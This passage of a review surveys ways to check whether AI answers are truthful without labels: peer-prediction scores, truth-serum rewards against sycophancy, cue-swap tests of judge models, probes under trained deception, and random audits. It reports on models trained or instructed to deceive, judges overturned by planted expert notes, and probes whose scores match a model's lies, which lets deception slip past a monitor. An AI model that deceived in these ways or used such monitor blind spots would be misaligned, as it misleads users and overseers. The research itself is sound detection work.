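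The forecasts are a weaker test of the rule than they seem. The theory predicts that the rule will fail if no model knows anything useful about an event, because there is then no informed minority to find.

The common-sense results are also hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote was right only 38.9% of the time. A gap that large requires many fairly close votes. Yet making the sampling more random changed only 1.5% of the winning answers on these questions, so the vote counting may have been flawed.

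The models were better at predicting the vote than at judging whether an answer was correct. The rule depends on predictions, but accurate ones can leave it with nothing to detect. If models correctly predict that most of them will make a mistake, that mistake is no more popular than expected.

### Using a weak model to compare answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a different kind of peer prediction that works on long written answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer A₂ is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer A₁. The score for A₁ is

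log P(A₂ given A₁) − log P(A₂).

For example, if reading A₁ raises the probability of A₂ from 10% to 40%, A₁ scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often anticipate other people's mistakes, while a misleading answer helps less in predicting what others will say.

They tested this on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, using the answer key only to measure accuracy. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Direct judging by a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

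Small experts were often better than large ones at detecting deception. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so its predictions depend more on what it has just read. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

The scores tracked accuracy much less well outside technical subjects. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.66 in science, technology and mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A user who trusted the scores on general knowledge would tend to prefer the less accurate answers.

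The method could also follow a false majority. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half of a group of four. The method held up better with a smaller expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so a user would need some labels to set up the method well.

Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to deceive. In one experiment, the deception emerged from training on human feedback instead, and small experts could still detect it. Both cases differ from a group of models that sincerely share a misconception. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains several models on their combined answers, with updates scaled by how well their answers predict one another. It reports consistent gains, but only on mathematics.

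### Training a model with the truth serum

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum as a reward to stop a model from changing its answers to please users. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3-3B on 800 true-or-false questions, each accompanied by a user's opinion. The model answered each question 64 times and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The software scored each of the 64 responses as if it came from a different respondent.

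The model then answered 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion. The opinion changed 23% of its answers before training and only 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%, almost the same as after training with correct answers. Accuracy without the opinion fell by two points. The training therefore seems to have made the model stick to the answers it would give without the opinion, rather than teaching it to correct its own mistakes.

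This fits the theory, in which the samples are evidence of the model's own belief, but other results are harder to explain. The prediction score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives, yet rewarding it alone reduced the changes by almost 14 points. Rewarding the information score alone made the model give the same answer to every question. On the true-or-false questions, the full method had little effect on three of the four other models tested.

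The truth serum gives no reward when all 64 responses agree and predict that agreement with certainty, whereas a majority vote rewards them all. Neither method pushes the model away from a unanimous mistake.

### Agreement on a cheap feature

Respondents can earn high scores by coordinating on something irrelevant. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but anyone can see how long it is. If all the students give long essays high grades, their grades will agree perfectly.

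Some peer-prediction methods compare grades across many essays, so students gain nothing by giving every essay the same grade. But length varies between essays, so grades based on length look informative. Gao and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward if it uses only the students' reports and has no advance information about the distribution of informative grades. Such a method can't distinguish the quality it was meant to measure from another feature that all the students see.

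Models could coordinate like this without intending to cheat. For example, they might all say that any contract with a section headed "Permitted use" permits copying. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed that models can agree even when no answer is correct. They gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, some pairs of models reached 0.35.

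Some scores also stay the same if a model reverses every answer. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a reward based on how often two models give each combination of answers. Suppose both say yes on 40% of questions, both say no on 40%, and they disagree in each direction on 10%. The calculation gives 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. If one model reverses all its answers, the result is −0.15, but the reward squares this number and so stays the same. The proof that honest answers earn the most therefore holds only up to a relabelling, such as swapping every yes and no. Mytsyk and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the truth serum, and rely on the model starting out mostly honest.

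### When a few trusted checks work better

If students grade essays by their length, a teacher could discourage this by having a teaching assistant grade some of the essays and rewarding students who agree with the assistant. Gao and colleagues argue that, for the remaining essays, a fixed reward is better than peer prediction.

Suppose that careful students agree with one another, and with the assistant, 80% of the time. Students who grade by length always agree with one another but agree with the assistant only 50% of the time. Each agreement earns 1 point, and careful reading costs the equivalent of 0.1 points. If the assistant checks a share p of the essays, the average payoffs are:

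| Payment for unchecked essays | Careful grading | Grading by length | Careful grading pays more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for agreeing with another student | 0.8 − 0.1 | 0.5p + (1 − p) | p is above 60% |
| The same fixed payment for everyone, F | 0.8p + F(1 − p) − 0.1 | 0.5p + F(1 − p) | p is above 33% |

Rewarding agreement between students makes the problem worse, because the checks have to outweigh the points that students earn by coordinating. With the fixed reward, careful grading is also each student's best choice whatever the others do. This example uses invented numbers and the simplest peer-prediction method, but Gao and colleagues prove that the fixed reward needs fewer checks under a condition that every applicable method they knew of satisfied.

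The comparison applies only roughly to AI. A model doesn't find careful reading tiring, although training may still favour a superficial feature if it is easier to learn. The argument also assumes that the assistant's errors are unrelated to essay length. If the company's lawyer also tends to stop reading at "Permitted use", checking the models against the lawyer would reward the same mistake.

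## Testing whether a signal tracks something other than truth

Without a lawyer, the company can't check whether a signal gave the right answer about its contract. But it can change the contract, the prompt or the training run and see how the signal responds. Some of these audits need no labels, and others need only a few.

### Reversing an irrelevant cue

Suppose a judge model has to pick the better of two answers. A tester labels one of them, chosen at random, as dating from 1950 and the other as dating from 2025, then swaps the labels and runs the judge again. The text of the answers hasn't changed, so the same answer is still better. If the judge now picks the other answer, one of its two verdicts was wrong.

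Let F be the share of verdicts that flip, and let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates on the two versions. Each flip contains exactly one error, so

(e₁ + e₂)/2 ≥ F/2.

If 38% of the verdicts flip, the average error rate over the two versions is at least 19%, and the tester can work this out without labels. The same reasoning works for yes-or-no questions. The real error rate could be much higher, because verdicts that are wrong on both versions don't flip.

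*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on six older judges. Swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first of two answers to factual questions by 30 percentage points. At least 30% of its verdicts must have flipped, and possibly more, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If one answer in each pair really was better, then one of the two verdicts in each flip was wrong, so GPT-4o's average error rate was at least 15%. For Claude 3 Haiku the change was 71 points on creative writing, where it is harder to defend the assumption that one answer is better. Most of the judges never mentioned the dates in their explanations.

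Newer judges that gather their own evidence are vulnerable too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to inspect the files and databases that another AI system had worked on. They took the majority verdict from three runs, then from three more runs with a note saying that an expert had reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. One judge confirmed that all 200 customer records were in a database, but still failed the work because the note said an expert had failed it.

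Without labels, a tester can't tell which verdict changes introduced errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the note overturned 18% of the right verdicts, but it also corrected 30% of the wrong ones. Telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews cut these rates to 5% and 12%.

#### False alarms

Some verdicts flip even when nothing has changed. The 2026 study *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* reworded the policies that judges had to apply, without changing their meaning. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewording, but it also changed 6.8% when the input stayed the same. Random flips still count toward the lower limit on errors, but only flips beyond the random rate are evidence that the wording affected the verdicts. For other judges, moving a policy's exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts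 beyond the random flips. This matters to a company whose answer depends on an exception deep in a long policy.

An edit can also change the meaning by accident. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests of three language models that used changes such as misspellings and paraphrases. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, but when the researchers checked 937 failures by hand, only about 62% were real faults. If that share held for all the failures, the true failure rate would be about 11%. Swapping two labels is less likely to change the meaning than rewriting a question is.

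#### Changes that should alter the verdict

A judge that always answers yes would pass every one of these tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore combines harmless edits, such as extra blank lines, with edits that turn a good response into a bad one. A reliable judge should keep its verdict after the harmless edits and change it after the others.

In a test of this kind, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had one small model write two responses to each conversation, one that met a given requirement and one that broke it. Another small model judged each response separately. If the responses were as intended, the judge was right about both in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs. It gave both responses the same verdict in 39.6%, so it was wrong about one of them, and it was wrong about both in 17.8%. That makes at least 37.6% of all its verdicts wrong.

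The company could add a sentence to its agreement forbidding anyone to copy the documents, regardless of any other clause. If the signal still favours the answer that copying is allowed, it isn't responding to the contract. If the signal switches to no, that is weaker evidence that it tracks what the contract permits, because a model might notice a blunt prohibition and still miss an exception that depends on a definition twenty pages earlier.

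#### Cues that nobody thought to test

Reversing a planted cue doesn't test for cues that nobody planted. To search more widely, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model read 30 job, loan or university applications and propose features that might affect decisions. Other software then wrote versions of up to 2,500 applications with and without each feature. The researchers looked for features that flipped decisions more often in one direction than the other, because random flips tend to cancel out.

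It found some influences that earlier manual tests had not covered, such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants who belonged to a minority religion. But the model that proposes the features may overlook the same things as the researchers.

The effect of a claim's popularity is harder to test than the effect of a date or a religion, because a tester can't make "bats are blind" unpopular while leaving the claim the same. Adding "most people believe this" would only test whether the model responds to being told that a claim is popular.

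### Looking for other solutions

Probes can learn different features for reasons unrelated to the data. In the experiment with Alice the anti-capitalist, CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, yet some matched her answers and others matched the correct ones. A user could check for such a split without labels by training many probes with different starting weights and prompts, then comparing the answers of those with equally low loss. If the probes fall into two groups that disagree, the signal doesn't determine a single answer. The prompts should vary too because, according to Farquhar and colleagues, nobody has a principled reason to prefer one prompt over another.

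Changing only the random seed may miss larger sources of variation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each of its probes on labelled data from 100 seeds. Choosing the seed that did best on validation data, rather than a typical one, lowered test loss by a median of 0.003, while changing the probe's design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

Training runs can also agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. In *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026), networks that differed only in their random seed were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but their predictions diverged on other inputs. The company should therefore compare its probes on unusual contracts as well as typical ones.

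Retraining finds only the solutions that training tends to reach. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) trained ten models on METABRIC, a collection of breast cancer data, then searched for accurate models that worked differently. It found three, which relied on entirely different genes from the first ten. The paper suggests measuring how quickly accuracy falls as the search rules out earlier solutions, but hasn't tested whether this shows how much the data leave undetermined. For CCS, the search would have to be limited to simple probes, since a flexible enough probe can reach the lowest loss with any yes-or-no rule.

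Agreement between samples doesn't prove that a task has only one reasonable answer. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed details from programming tasks so that several readings were possible, and sampled up to 25 programs per task. On many tasks, the models settled on one reading every time, so the samples gave no sign that the description was incomplete.

### Data that separate coinciding features

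As with the two reporters in the diamond example, no score computed from the data can show which of two features a signal tracks if they coincide throughout. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this in September with a simple game. The prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival:

| Who is asking | True answer | Answer the game calls for |
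|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Jayabahu trained probes on ally trials, using the true answers as labels. On these trials, the true answer is also the answer the game calls for, so training a probe to find one also trains it to find the other. On rival trials, the two answers are always opposite, so a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the answer the game calls for must add up to 1.

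The main test used a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, and did so on every trial. At the model's final layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, and so 0.994 for the false answer. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the low score did not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth.

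The second set of probes also had twice as many training examples, so separating the two features may not explain all of the improvement. Because the prompt states the secret value, the probes may have read a stored copy of it rather than a belief.

Ordinary validation would not have exposed the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu used instructions instead of rewards to make Llama-3.1-8B deceive rivals, and compared two probes on the same prompt. Both probes classified every new ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 for truth and the second had 0.986. The probes differed only in that the second was trained on ally trials under another prompt.

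A probe can still track truth when another feature coincides with it in the training data. In another study of eliciting latent knowledge, Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on a model's middle layers in truthful contexts generally also worked in untruthful ones. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes also worked at earlier layers and failed only at later ones. But to choose a layer, a user needs data in which the features differ. Here, that means labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying.

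#### Separating quality from length

The same problem arises when developers try to correct a judge that favours long answers. Suppose a judge treats a long answer as worth 3.5 points and a short one as worth 3. The long answer might be worth 2 points with a bonus of 1.5 for its length, or it might be worth 3.5 with no bonus. The judge would give the same verdicts either way.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't show how much of a judge's preference for elaborate answers is due to their quality and how much to a bias towards elaboration. Let answer i have quality θᵢ, let xᵢ be 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and let c be the bonus the judge gives for elaboration. The judge's verdicts depend on θᵢ + cxᵢ. Adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting δ from c leaves all these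 sums unchanged. In 48 tests with real judges, making up to 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about the bonus.

Writing each answer in both a terse and an elaborate style separates a judge's preference for style from the quality of the answer. The two versions of an answer have the same quality, so the judge's choice between them reflects only its preference for a style and any preference for the first or second position. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version in every such pair.

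Correcting for length can make a method less accurate when length is related to quality. In a set of news summaries where longer ones tended to be better, Xu and colleagues' method identified 52% of the best summaries without the correction and 43% with it. The two-style test also works only for features that a writer can change without changing the content, so it can't distinguish a true claim from a popular one.

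### Comparing different kinds of signal

If repeated sampling gives yes and a probe gives no, at least one of them is wrong. When two signals disagree on a share D of yes-or-no questions that have right answers, their average error rate is at least D/2, for the same reason as in the cue-reversal test. The disagreements also show the user which questions to check. Signals of different kinds are more useful than repeats of the same kind, which tend to make the same mistakes.

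Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both signals may follow a belief that is common in the training data. Suppose that a user compares two signals on 1,000 questions, and that both follow a popular misconception on 100 of them. On the other 900, each is wrong 10% of the time, independently:

| | Questions | At least one signal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signals disagree | 162 | 162 |
| Signals agree | 838 | 109 |

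The comparison exposes 162 of the 171 questions with ordinary errors but none of the 100 misconceptions. If the user accepts every answer on which the signals agree, 13% of those answers will be wrong. A formal proof, which some developers require before giving a reward, is more independent because its validity doesn't depend on what people believe.

A probe's scores can even match a model's lies. In Jayabahu's main test, the ally-trained probes' scores matched the model's false answers to rivals almost perfectly. A monitor that compared these scores with the model's answers would have found few conflicts.

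A simpler test is to compare a judge's findings with its own verdict. Brown and colleagues examined the correct verdicts that their note had overturned. Sonnet 4.6 had reached the correct conclusion before deferring to the expert in 67% of these cases, and Opus 4.7 in 75%. They used the correct answers to sort the cases, but a reader without those answers could still notice when a judge confirms that the work is complete and then fails it. This check would miss the judges that invented evidence or stopped looking too soon.

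### Partial answer keys

A user who can't label every question can often label some of the easy ones, which can show that a signal fails even on simple cases. A signal that succeeds on them may still fail on harder questions, just as training on easy labels helped only sometimes. Zhang and colleagues, who tested models on finance exams, cite earlier work in which AI judges without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. A test of easy questions would therefore make such a judge look better than it is.

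A tester can also mix in items whose answers they already know. A lawyer could draft twenty agreements, hide an exception to the copying clause in half of them, and slip all twenty in among the company's real ones. This would test whether the signal finds the kind of exception the lawyer thought of.

If the user can wait, actual outcomes provide labels for forecasts. The company could record a model's predictions about contract disputes and score them when the courts decide. Disputes that are decided quickly will make up most of the early results and may be easier to predict than long ones.

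#### How many answers to audit

A random audit can put a limit on the error rate, including errors that nobody anticipated. Suppose that experts check n answers, picked at random from those the signal accepted. If the true error rate among accepted answers is p, the chance that the sample contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 answers, this falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. Finding no errors in 100 answers therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%. For larger samples the limit is roughly 3/n:

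| Answers audited, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Finding one error in 100 raises the limit to 4.7%. An audit of this size would almost certainly have exposed the problem in the finance exams. There, 5.8% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, so a random sample of 100 would have contained at least one error 99.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field, and reporting how many errors remain among the answers that pass.

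The formula assumes that the answers are independent. A hundred clauses from five agreements based on the same template may provide little more evidence than five clauses. Xu and colleagues faced this problem when they used small sets of trusted labels to decide whether to correct a judge for length. With ten or more labels per set, their method made no harmful corrections in 6,000 decisions. If those decisions were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.05%. But they came from only 60 groups of answers, so Xu and colleagues put the limit at 6%, using a slightly more cautious formula.

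The limit also covers only errors that the auditors can recognise. If the company's lawyers notice one error in five, finding none in 100 answers shows that noticeable errors are below 3%, so the total could be as high as 15%. If they share the model's misreading completely, they will find no errors however many contracts they check, though auditors with different training might find some.

#### How many labels an AI judge can save

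Expert labels are expensive, so developers often combine a few of them with many verdicts from an AI judge. Suppose a judge accepts 88% of a model's 10,000 answers. On another 100 answers, the judge accepts 90 and experts accept 84. The judge's acceptance rate is 6 percentage points too high on these, so the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 82%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much such methods can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, n labels combined with any number of AI verdicts are worth at most

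n / (1 − ρ²)

labels on their own. They prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are. In that case, the judge can save at most half of the labels. The result covers every method that picks answers to label at random and gives unbiased estimates.

An example shows why the saving is small. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its judge correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The judge rejects 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. In this case ρ² is 0.39, and 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as useful as about 164 labels alone.

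In tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, adding a model's judgments less than doubled the value of the labels in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. In theory, the savings can be larger when judging is easier than answering. For instance, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters.

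Leaving out expert labels can bias the results as well as make them less precise, because judges tend to underrate models stronger than themselves. If several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge does plus some questions the judge gets wrong, the judge ranks them in reverse order of accuracy.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance in the estimate. If a user can justify limits on those rates in advance, the theorem no longer applies and fewer labels may be enough. But without labels from similar contracts, the company would have little basis for choosing the limits.

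Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to human reviewers. If the company's office staff are no more accurate at judging the model's answers than the model is at answering, their judgments can replace at most half of the lawyer's.
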